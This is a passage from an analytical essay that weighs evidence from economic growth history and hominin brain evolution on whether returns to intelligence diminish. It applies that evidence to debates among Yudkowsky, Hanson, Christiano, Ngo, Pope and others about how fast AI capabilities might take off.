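The curve fits even less well when it includes the period of brain growth. Roodman extended the data back to 1 million BC and found that an economy starting then had a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off. Our ancestors may have been lucky, and nobody would be around to study the cases where growth failed. But the way growth works may also have changed. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because language had already transformed how ideas spread. His main estimate of acceleration therefore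 covers only people whose brains had already stopped growing, and it can't show whether earlier brain growth had increasing returns.

### Can the data distinguish steps from a smooth curve?

The usual sources in economic history can't settle this because they are less independent than they look. Kremer, DeLong and Roodman all rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas for much of the period before modern records. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison's estimates, another standard source, also draw heavily on the atlas before 1500. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had "not often" just "pulled numbers out of the sky".

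Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the idea that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy in the period before industrialization. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He argued that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

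The population data are so uncertain that changing one estimate can remove an apparent acceleration. In Kremer's table, the population grew more than fortyfold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, doubling about every 1,850 years on average. It then doubled every 1,130 years until 1500. But if 231 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be the same. In one historical database, whose error ranges Roodman uses, the uncertainty for that date is 75 per cent in either direction.

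Estimates of b also vary with the data and method. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives another range for economic growth.

| Source | What it measured | b |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | population from 1 million BC | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| AI Impacts | size of the economy | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| Roodman | world output from 10,000 BC | 1.55 |
| Garfinkel | population up to 1700 | about 0.8 to 1.5 |

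The row for Kremer gives estimates from two samples, one ending in 1960 and the other in 1980. Garfinkel's range includes both steady exponential growth (b = 1) and fairly strong acceleration. This range counts against Kremer's simple model, in which b is 2, but doesn't rule out a weaker version.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to be very useful. But he pointed out that discarding them removes evidence against smooth acceleration as well as evidence for it. He also argued that a model with a series of separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Growth since 1500, he argued, looks much more like continuous acceleration than a switch between constant rates.

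Garfinkel replied that a change of era could take several centuries and look smooth in the data. New crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also boosted the Old World's population after 1500, which makes the underlying trend harder to see. He saw no reason to expect one equation to cover hunting, farming and industrial societies, because they work so differently. For example, people who move constantly can't build up fields, herds and stores the way settled farmers can. He suggested that human evolution may have been the main source of growth for much of the hunting era.

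Christiano thought a step up in growth was most plausible for farming. If wild food stays roughly constant while farmed food grows, total growth speeds up once farmed food becomes a large share of the total. He saw no equally simple reason for a step at the start of industry. Roodman's tests suggest a step at the start of industry instead, because his smooth curve fits worst in the nineteenth century. Growth clearly sped up overall, but the evidence is too poor to show whether it did so in steps.

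Hanson's mode for the hunting era has even weaker support. It relies on Weiss's estimate of half a million people, but Roodman noticed that the inhabited area and population density in Weiss's paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The error may be in the density, since Edward Deevey used a far lower one in a similar calculation, but the population estimate needs checking before anyone uses it to measure growth.

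### Which innovations matter most?

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky offered another explanation for jumps in growth. He argued that the most powerful innovations change the process that produces further innovations. Hanson, who quotes the argument in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, summarises it as a ranking:

1. A new process for finding better designs, such as natural selection, brains with culture, or an AI able to redesign itself.
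2. An improvement to how an existing process works, such as sex in biology, or writing and science in human culture.
3. An ordinary invention that makes other inventions possible.

The genetic changes that natural selection produces rarely alter how selection itself works. Sex is an exception, because it mixes genes from two parents and gives selection new combinations to act on. Similarly, writing and science help people think together without redesigning their brains. On this view, growth could speed up after brains stopped changing, but the arrival of brains with culture should have been a much bigger change than farming or industry.

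Hanson tested that prediction against history. The last three major transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he judged that they raised growth rates by similar amounts. He also doubted the causes Yudkowsky had proposed. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming, so farming more likely led to writing than the reverse. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places and periods without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support.

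Hanson's objections to writing and science as causes are persuasive, but his comparison of the transitions is weaker. His claim that the human transition was about as large as the others depends on comparing animal brain growth with human economic growth, which he says in his own paper are not directly comparable. Without that comparison, only the farming and industrial transitions remain, and Yudkowsky ranks neither in the top group. The growth data therefore can't be used to test Yudkowsky's most important prediction.

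Yudkowsky's ranking is weak because he gives no independent way to measure how deeply an innovation changes the process behind it, so it is easy to decide after the fact that whatever sped up growth was a deep change. Hanson adds that someone can be able to change how they think without knowing which changes would help.

### How far can past curves be extended?

If new growth modes keep arriving, the speeds of past ones may suggest how fast the next will be. Hanson divided the industrial doubling time by each of the three past increases in speed and got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. These results may be less precise than their closeness suggests, because one of the three increases is the jump from animal brains. The plain sum of exponentials gives a much wider range, from less than three weeks to four years.

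Hanson's forecast also changed as he revised the model, from a doubling time between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) to "days, not years" in the abstract of the later version. The date of the next growth mode is even harder to predict. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976.

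AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in separate modes rather than along a smoothly accelerating curve, the current mode might continue more slowly than the curve implies until a new mode suddenly takes over. Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that either reading leaves a good chance of explosive growth this century, though he acknowledges that there is no strong reason to expect new modes to follow a regular pattern.

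Yudkowsky objected to extending either kind of curve because a growth curve depends on its causes, and a mind able to redesign itself would change them. Growth over time could then look completely different, even if the same effort still produced the same improvement. Hanson replied that his forecast did not assume any particular next innovation, and that anyone unconvinced by Yudkowsky's untested theory could reasonably rely on the historical pattern.

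Yudkowsky is right that a curve can fail when its causes change, but the change may slow growth instead of speeding it up. The population curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but it failed long before then. The growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because people were having fewer children. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, since births fall once incomes are high enough, but nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the population curve alone.

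## Does the fossil record rule out diminishing returns to intelligence?

Hominin fossils, unlike the records of economic growth since farming began, cover a period when brains improved. Yudkowsky argues that the fossils show no sign of diminishing returns to natural selection.

The fossil record counts against very steep diminishing returns to intelligence, but milder ones fit it about as well as returns that don't diminish. The difference matters a great deal if intelligence can improve itself, because a modest change in returns can then turn slow growth into explosive growth.

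### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky makes the argument in several parts of his 2013 report. In order, its premises are:

1. Later improvements in hominin intelligence did not take longer and longer to evolve.
2. Brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must still have been worth its cost.
3. No other species caught up with hominins, although some should have if each improvement was much harder than the last.
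4. Mutations with very small advantages rarely spread, so the ones that did spread must have brought a reasonable benefit.

Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence grew in proportion to the total amount of selection, or somewhat faster. He also assumes that selection worked much the same way throughout. Nothing as important as the evolution of sex changed the process while mammals were evolving, so no improvement in selection could have hidden a slowdown.

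### Did improvements take longer and longer?

Yudkowsky's example of steep diminishing returns is a world in which each improvement takes ten times as long as the one before. He gives 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He also raises the objection that if the earlier step improved intelligence ten times as much as the later one, returns fell steeply even though the later step was quicker.

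Brain size gives a rough check, but the answer depends on which brain size represents *Homo erectus*:

| Brain size used for *Homo erectus* | Growth before *Homo erectus* (per million years) | Growth after it (per million years) |
|---|---|---|
| 950 cubic centimetres, the species average | 23% | 20% |
| 720 cubic centimetres, the earliest skulls | 15% | 35% |

The earliest skulls are a better choice than the species average, because the later step begins when the species appeared. They show growth speeding up, while the average shows it slowing slightly, by far less than a factor of ten.

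However, brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence. To judge intelligence itself, Yudkowsky relies on evidence such as throat shapes, tools and campfires, which he says "just sort of look linear" or slightly better than linear. He is reporting an impression rather than a measurement, and tools and campfires reflect shared knowledge as well as intelligence.

### Cheaper thinking and bigger brains

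Yudkowsky explains the efficiency premise by comparing brains with lighting. If your rooms are already as bright as you like, more efficient bulbs will reduce your electricity bill. But if you had been putting up with dim rooms because light was expensive, you might install so many new bulbs that your bill goes up. Economists call this second outcome the Jevons paradox.

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so it can do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue still produced extra thinking, and that the extra thinking still improved survival or reproduction.

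This reasoning assumes that the wiring did improve. Yudkowsky argues that organ size can evolve quickly, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. That is plausible, but fossils don't preserve wiring, so nobody can check directly whether it improved.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky describes the result as "increasing marginal returns to brain size" over time. This means that extra brain tissue was worth more to later hominins than to earlier ones, presumably because later brains had better wiring. It doesn't mean that each addition to a particular hominin's brain was worth more than the one before.

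Brains can grow as they become more efficient even if returns diminish throughout. Suppose the benefit of thinking is 20 times the square root of the amount of thinking (the numbers here are invented). Four times as much thinking then brings only twice the benefit. Each unit of brain uses up 1 unit of benefit and produces 1 unit of thinking, so the best brain size is 100 units. If better wiring doubles the thinking each unit produces, the best size rises to 200.

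The table shows what happens to the best brain size when efficiency doubles under different kinds of diminishing returns.

| How the benefit grows | Change in best brain size |
|---|---|
| With the square root of thinking | doubles |
| With the fourth root of thinking | rises by 26% |
| With the logarithm of thinking | stays the same |
| Not at all beyond a fixed amount of thinking | halves |

Brain growth therefore counts against returns that diminish as steeply as a logarithm, but it doesn't rule out milder diminishing returns. Similarly, human-sized brains evolve in González-Forero's model of brain evolution even though each extra unit of skill brings in less energy than the one before.

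Brains could also have grown because energy became easier to get. The limit on feeding time that Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated may also explain why apes don't have bigger brains, as Yong (2012) reports in *Q*. A gorilla can be three times as big as a person and still have a smaller brain. In the square-root example, halving the effort needed to feed each gram of brain tissue makes the best brain size four times as large, even if the wiring doesn't improve. We can't tell from growth in brain size alone whether brains became more efficient, easier to feed or more useful.

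### Limits inside the brain

There are also reasons to expect diminishing returns from adding brain tissue. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, who thinks a "law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells is very likely. Larger brains use more energy, and communication accounts for 80 per cent of the human cortex's energy use.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how one part that is hard to expand can limit a whole system. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units couldn't produce a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, better wiring in one part of the brain might improve thinking only slightly if another part is the bottleneck.

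Diminishing returns to intelligence are compatible with the growth of hominin brains. Each addition of tissue to a brain with fixed wiring could add less intelligence than the last, while occasional improvements in wiring made further growth worthwhile again. In *New report*, Yudkowsky accordingly treats brain growth as evidence that larger brains became more valuable for fitness, and warns against using it to calculate how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

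Yudkowsky also suggests that size and wiring may have reinforced each other. A 1 per cent improvement that costs 1 million dollars is a bad investment for a company worth 10 million dollars but a good one for a company worth 1 billion. Similarly, better wiring is more valuable in a larger brain, and extra size is more valuable in a brain with better wiring. This could produce accelerating growth, but he sees very little way to estimate how strong the effect was.

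### What the end of brain growth implies

If growing brains are evidence that extra thinking was valuable, the end of brain growth could be evidence that it became less valuable. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility and thinks the benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off so much in very recent evolution that better wiring made brains smaller. People would not necessarily have become less intelligent, because a smaller brain with better wiring can do the same work.

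One reader of Yudkowsky's post called this reasoning circular because its only measure of the benefits is brain size. The objection has some force. If growth counts as evidence that thinking was valuable and shrinkage as evidence that it no longer was, brain size can't test the theory without a separate measure of efficiency or fitness.

Another possibility is that babies' heads became too large for safe births. Yudkowsky doubts that human heads have reached a hard limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Another reader replied that we should expect this even at the limit. Losing a mother harms a baby much more than being slightly less clever, so selection should keep most heads well below the dangerous size. Deaths in childbirth would then be uncommon but still happen, as was the case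 before modern medicine.

A third reader thought that other complications, such as babies being born feet first, cause more of these deaths. The dispute matters because difficult births could have stopped brain growth even if larger brains would have made people much more intelligent. The end of brain growth is therefore weak evidence for diminishing cognitive returns. The growth itself is also only weak evidence against them.

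### Why did no other species catch up?

Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest. Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence became much harder to improve at higher levels, we should see a similar pattern, with no species far ahead of the others. For example, full grammar would have been much harder to evolve than a simple "protolanguage" without it, so chimpanzees should have had time to develop protolanguage while hominins were slowly evolving grammar.

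Hominins had close rivals. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and made similarly complex tools until about 40,000 years ago. If Tattersall and colleagues are right, large brains evolved independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Humans have been the only highly intelligent hominins for little more than 1 per cent of the three million years since hominin brains began to grow.

A small, constant advantage can be enough for a species to end up alone. Suppose two equally numerous species compete for the same food and one leaves 1 per cent more offspring per generation. After about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, it outnumbers the other by 99 to 1.

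Chimpanzees are a different case, because they may have faced much weaker selection for the abilities that set humans apart. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. If so, we shouldn't expect chimpanzees to catch up, whatever the returns to selection.

Returns diminish if, for example, intelligence grows with the square root of accumulated selection. In that case, if two species face equal selection but one starts a million years earlier, the earlier one is 41 per cent more intelligent after the later one's first million years and 5 per cent more intelligent after its first ten million. But if they start together and one faces ten times as much selection, it stays about 3.2 times as intelligent as the other indefinitely.

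Yudkowsky himself notes that poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge from richer ones, but useful mutations in hominins could not spread to chimpanzees. This is another reason the gap between the two lineages could last. We can therefore infer little about returns to intelligence from the absence of chimpanzee rivals unless we know how strongly selection acted on both lineages.

### How small can a useful mutation be?

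The argument about mutations uses two standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose carriers of a new mutation leave a share s more surviving offspring than average, and the population has N members. Then, approximately:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2·ln(N)/s

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The chance is low even for useful mutations because a new one starts in a single individual, who may die young or happen not to pass it on. In a population of 10,000, with 25 years per generation, the formulas give:

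| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 614 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,840 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,400 | 460,000 |

Population size only modestly affects how long a mutation takes to spread through a population. In Yudkowsky's example of half a million individuals, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations.

If mutations become one-tenth as beneficial, a tenth as many spread, and each one that spreads raises fitness a tenth as much. With the same supply of new mutations, fitness then improves a hundredth as fast. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the benefits of individual mutations can't have fallen very far while hominins were still evolving quickly.

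The problem is worse for improvements that have to come in order. About 72,000 generations have passed since *Homo erectus* appeared 1.8 million years ago. That is enough for 39 mutations with a 1 per cent advantage to spread one after another, but for only about four with a 0.1 per cent advantage.

If a mutation is useful only in combination with others, selection can do little to favour it until most of the others are common. MIRI's reply gives the example of an ability that needs ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, so that only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Yudkowsky thinks this limit on selection helps explain why human brains still look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, even if selection for intelligence became much stronger.

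The formulas imply that in a population of 10,000, the benefit of each mutation could fall thirtyfold, from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and selection would still be much more powerful than chance. A mutation with no effect has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading by luck, and one with a 0.1 per cent advantage is 40 times as likely to spread.

Selection can also act without new mutations, because intelligence depends on many genes and a population already contains many variants of them. Suppose a variant already makes up 5 per cent of the copies of a gene in the same population and has a 0.1 per cent advantage. Under a standard formula developed by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, it has about an 86 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. Many such variants can spread at the same time.

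The argument therefore rules out extremely small benefits, but it doesn't show that benefits stayed constant. It also applies only to fitness, and a mutation's effect on fitness can be very different from its effect on intelligence.

### When a small improvement brings a large reward

Competition can keep fitness returns high while cognitive returns fall. Suppose the typical variation in intelligence is 10 points and a mutation adds 1 point, moving an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. If the typical variation later narrows to 1 point, a mutation that adds only 0.1 points also moves an average person to the 54th percentile.

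If the number of children depends only on rank, both mutations bring the same fitness advantage and are equally likely to spread, even though the gain in intelligence has fallen by 90 per cent. The drop doesn't appear in the mutation formulas because they include only the effect on fitness.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that sexual selection could have this effect if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer. He says we should then lower our estimate of how much each improvement in thinking was worth outside the competition for mates. Competition for food, allies or status could work the same way.

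This kind of competition may have been important. Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, credits Robin Dunbar's work with establishing the consensus that social complexity played a central part in primate brain evolution, a view known as the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tended to live in larger groups. Other comparisons and models give more weight to foraging, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of intelligence came from such competition.

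Conversely, large gains in thinking can bring little gain in fitness. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. Hanson's blog post *Whence Better Brains?* suggests that people with high IQs probably gained large advantages only in the recent era of cheap energy, and that their tendency to have fewer children reduces those advantages today. Brain growth could therefore stop even if further improvements in thinking were possible and would be very useful for science.

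### Was selection getting stronger?

Yudkowsky concedes that the more hominins did with their brains, the more their survival and reproduction probably depended on intelligence. A scorpion may gain more from better armour, while a person competing with other people is more likely to gain from a better brain. Stronger selection for intelligence could make it grow faster even if returns were constant.

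In the table's invented example, selection triples every period. With constant returns, each unit of selection adds 10 points of intelligence. With diminishing returns, intelligence is 10 times the square root of accumulated selection.

| Period | Selection in the period | Accumulated selection | Intelligence with constant returns | Intelligence with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
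| 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 130 | 36 |
| 4 | 27 | 40 | 400 | 63 |

Intelligence appears to accelerate in both cases. With diminishing returns, it rises by 10, 16 and 27 points in the last three periods, even though each unit of selection adds only about 1 point in the last period, compared with 10 in the first. A graph of intelligence against time can therefore curve upward even when returns have fallen tenfold.

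There are good reasons to think that selection varied this much. Christiano argues that the rewards for different skills can change very quickly as a species and its environment change. Du and colleagues concluded that selection for larger brains came in short episodes. Selection was also very weak on average. Brains grew by about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation, while brain volume typically varies by about 90 cubic centimetres among people of the same sex. Selection strong enough to make brains grow 100 times as fast would still have added only about 1 cubic centimetre per generation.

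Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared. He also mentions a 2007 study by Hawks and colleagues, which estimated that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began. Much of that change probably involved traits such as milk digestion, skin colour and adaptation to new foods, so it may be weak evidence about intelligence.

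He replies that strong selection should have produced large improvements, so anyone who thinks selection on hominin brains was extremely strong should also find it plausible that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees. He argues that a small gap in intelligence, strong selection and sharply falling benefits from each mutation could not all have occurred together, because mutations with such small benefits would hardly have spread.

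That combination does look unlikely. But strong selection with moderately diminishing returns could have produced a large gap in intelligence, and contests in which slight improvements brought large rewards could have produced a smaller one. Yudkowsky considers an explanation involving diminishing returns "baroque", or needlessly complicated. The version with moderately diminishing returns needs only one extra assumption, that intelligence became more important to survival and reproduction over time, and Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened.

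### What reinvestment adds

Natural selection, an external process, improved hominin brains. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a mind's own intelligence determined how quickly it improved, an idea he calls "folding in" the curve. He describes this feedback in words and does not derive a growth rate from the fossils. The equations and tables below are an original illustration of the idea, not a published result.

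Let I be intelligence and P the total amount of selection or other improving work so far. Suppose that

I = P^a

If the exponent a is 1, intelligence grows in proportion to accumulated work, so returns are constant. Returns diminish if a is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. If a is 1/2, for example, doubling intelligence requires four times as much accumulated work.

Under natural selection of constant strength, P grows at a steady rate. With reinvestment, it grows in proportion to intelligence:

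dP/dt = c·I

Here c is a constant that sets the pace. A small increase in P raises I by a·P^(a−1) times as much, so

dI/dt = a·P^(a−1)·c·I

Since P equals I^(1/a), this becomes

dI/dt = a·c·I^(2 − 1/a)

This has the same form as the general growth equation dx/dt = c·x^b, with b = 2 − 1/a. Growth is exponential if a is 1 (b = 1), faster than exponential if a is above 1, and linear if a is 1/2 (b = 0). Reinvestment therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, because returns can diminish fast enough to cancel most of its effect.

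In the next table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent per period. Without reinvestment, the amount of work done to improve intelligence stays the same in every period.

| Value of a | Without reinvestment, after 20 periods | With reinvestment, after 10 periods | With reinvestment, after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1/2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
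| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | no finite value |

Without reinvestment, the results range only from 1.7 to 4.0 and would be hard to tell apart using hominin fossils. With reinvestment, the same values of *a* produce anything from less than a doubling to unlimited growth.

Yudkowsky expects most self-improving minds either to get stuck or to break through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow range in between. In this model that range is fairly wide. When *a* is between 1/2 and 1, the mind gains more intelligence in each period than in the one before, but its percentage growth rate falls, so it keeps improving without getting stuck or exploding.

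Logarithmic returns are much worse. In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky considered a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and said this gives basically the same growth as a constant rate. If the quantity rises from 1,000 to 1 million, its growth rate only doubles. A reader worked out that the growth is slightly faster than linear but slower than exponential.

### How well do fossils pin down the returns?

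Estimating a requires a figure for accumulated selection, and fossils don't provide one. Suppose selection for intelligence began 7 million years ago and brains started growing 3 million years ago. If selection was equally strong throughout, its total rose from 4 million years' worth to 7 million, an increase of 75 per cent. If intelligence tripled along with brain size, a is about 2. But if selection was ten times as strong during the last 3 million years, its total rose from 4 million years' worth to the equivalent of 34 million, and a is only about 0.5.

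The table shows the results of this calculation for different strengths of selection, and for the case where intelligence increased tenfold because brains became better organised as well as larger.

| Strength of selection in the last 3 million years, compared with before | a if intelligence tripled | a if intelligence rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2.7 times as strong | 1.0 | 2.1 |
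| 10 times as strong | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 times as strong | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With reinvestment, these values give anything from slowing growth to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of a also depends on when we start counting selection. If we start with the first animal brains, about 550 million years ago, and assume selection was always equally strong, the last 3 million years add only about half a per cent to the total. A tripling of intelligence would then put a at about 200. We can't tell from fossils which starting date is right, or whether a single power law describes the whole period.

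Hominin evolution may also have included some reinvestment. If cleverer rivals made selection for intelligence stronger, P grew faster as I increased. Suppose it grew in proportion to I, and intelligence grew at the constant percentage rate that Lee and Wolpoff found for brain size. Then b is 1, so a is also 1. In that case the fossil curve already includes the feedback, so adding it would count it twice.

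Another uncertain assumption is that improving work grows in proportion to intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that intelligence is different from the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. If improving work grows only with the square root of intelligence, b becomes 1.5 − 1/a. With constant returns, b is then 0.5 and growth is slower than exponential. Exponential growth requires a to be 2.

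Thorstad also discusses a more general formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In those terms, a is 1 when difficulty stays the same and below 1 when it rises with intelligence. Thorstad accepts that returns can be high at one level of intelligence, but argues that this can't show they will stay high. Similarly, even if we knew the exact value of a for the period when hominin brains tripled in size, we would not know how hard the next tripling of intelligence would be.

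## Does the human case carry over to machines?

Human evolution is weak evidence about how fast machines can improve, because AI developers and natural selection improve minds so differently. Researchers now have better evidence. In late 2026 they estimated from a leading AI company's internal data that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

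### What was evolution selecting for?

Many arguments for a sudden leap in machine intelligence start from the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people. If modest changes to an ape's brain could lead to science, modest changes to an AI system might have an equally large effect.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, objects that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Natural selection gradually changes the traits it favours, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year.

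The AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who learns abstract algebra quickly because of years of practice with mathematics. A graph of the student's skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, even though their skill in physics had grown steadily.

Culture eventually made humans extremely successful, but for a long time natural selection did not favor it. Christiano's explanation is that selection can't favor a trait for benefits that will only reach distant descendants. People who pass on knowledge may also gain little from doing so, even if it greatly helps their group.

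This objection limits how much we can learn from the human case even if it is only possibly right. Suppose there is a one in three chance that evolution would produce a human-like leap if intelligence improves smoothly. The leap can then be at most three times as likely if intelligence improves in jumps. Someone who started 10 per cent confident in jumps should end up no more than 25 per cent confident.

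In a 2020 post, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's objection into two claims: that humans would have emerged less abruptly if evolution had selected for culture all along, and that developers will always select for whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo tests the first claim by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, selection probably missed those changes because it was favouring other traits, as Christiano suggests. If not, culture may be useful only to a species that already has many other abilities, and a leap may be hard to avoid.

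Ngo gives rough odds for three reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until a species has other skills | 40% |
| Culture would be useful, but selection on individuals rarely favours it, since a speaker needs a listener | 45% |
| The necessary skills are too complicated to evolve easily | 15% |

Arithmetic gives the first explanation some support, since raising copying accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average time a skill lasts. But one reader pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow smoothly.

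Ngo is also unsure that developers will select for the right things. They could spend years working on the wrong things while computers get faster, and then find a simple improvement that has a huge effect. Ngo gave Christiano a 50 per cent chance of being right about evolution and a 30 per cent chance of being right about developers. If the two were independent, the chance that Christiano was right about both would be 15 per cent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden leap, because the estimates were speculative and left out many other considerations.

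Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution was not selecting for usefulness and that progress might look different when developers select for it. But brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear plants. He argued that since relatively few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, small changes to a mind's design must sometimes open up many new abilities at once. He thought AI developers could come across such a change too. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by noting that evolution was different and then assuming that AI progress would be smooth.

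The human case is weaker evidence for jumps than Yudkowsky suggests, though he is right that Christiano's objection does not show progress will be smooth. Brains tripled in size over about three million years, which is a large change, and much of what people can now do comes from shared knowledge. Yudkowsky himself noted that AI systems such as GPT-3 were becoming capable across many subjects by learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, which is not how human intelligence evolved.

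In 2018, AI Impacts judged the argument from human evolution weak. It would have found the argument more convincing if individual humans were radically better than apes at kinds of thinking that evolution had plausibly favoured, and if that advantage explained human success better than shared knowledge does. The evidence on both points is still mixed, as the experiments with toddlers and apes illustrate.

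The assessment also considered whether machines could make a similar leap just by using more hardware. Adding hardware is one of the easier ways to improve a system, so if it brought outsized gains, developers would probably have added a lot already. A sudden leap would require those gains to have only just become possible for some reason.

### A bottleneck on learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a more specific reason why the human leap might not happen again. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems suddenly become capable in many areas and methods for keeping them safe stop working.

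Pope starts from the fact that an animal's learning mostly disappears when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes, which selection changes only slightly in each generation. Human culture got around this limit by letting people pass on some of what they had learned.

As a rough calculation, suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes only one. Even if just one ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope concludes that human progress sped up without any sudden improvement in individual brains. Brains had been improving gradually, but most of what they learned had been lost when people died.

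AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do train each new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier work would save little because each model takes so much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 per cent as much as the newest.

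Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expects neither to cause as big a jump as culture did. On this view, forecasters should study those processes directly rather than reason from evolution.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals already pass on more than genes. Parents teach and their young imitate them, mothers influence offspring through hormones, and beavers inherit dams. Kulveit argues that passing on learning is so useful that ways of doing it should evolve repeatedly. If passing on more would have brought an enormous benefit, it is odd that no other species took advantage of it.

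Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on learning well enough but lacked something worth passing on. Kulveit imagines a world where repeating a short, exact string of symbols casts a spell that greatly improves survival. Apes in that world might have been able to copy the string for millions of years before one of them stumbled on it and their lives changed abruptly. Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this kind. If so, AI systems could stumble on something similar, however efficiently developers train them.

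Another reader objected that without language, none of the channels Kulveit listed can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this strengthened the case for a sudden change, because language is the kind of invention that could appear abruptly and make many others possible.

The archaeological evidence doesn't fit a simple version of either account. If culture had quickly become 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, tools should have changed quickly too. In Paige and Perreault's counts, the number of steps needed to make the most complex tools rose from about 7 to 18 over some 600,000 years. Pope could reply that people at first passed on far less than one ten-thousandth of what they learned. But then that share would have grown gradually, and we would need to know why before deciding whether anything similar could happen in AI.

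Kulveit also doubts that AI training is as efficient as Pope suggests. If a user explained something new to GPT-4 in 2023, the model could not use it in a new conversation. AI systems that lose what they learn during use have a bottleneck similar to the one Pope describes in animals. By Pope's own reasoning, progress could speed up if developers found an efficient way for many copies of a model to keep and share what they learned.

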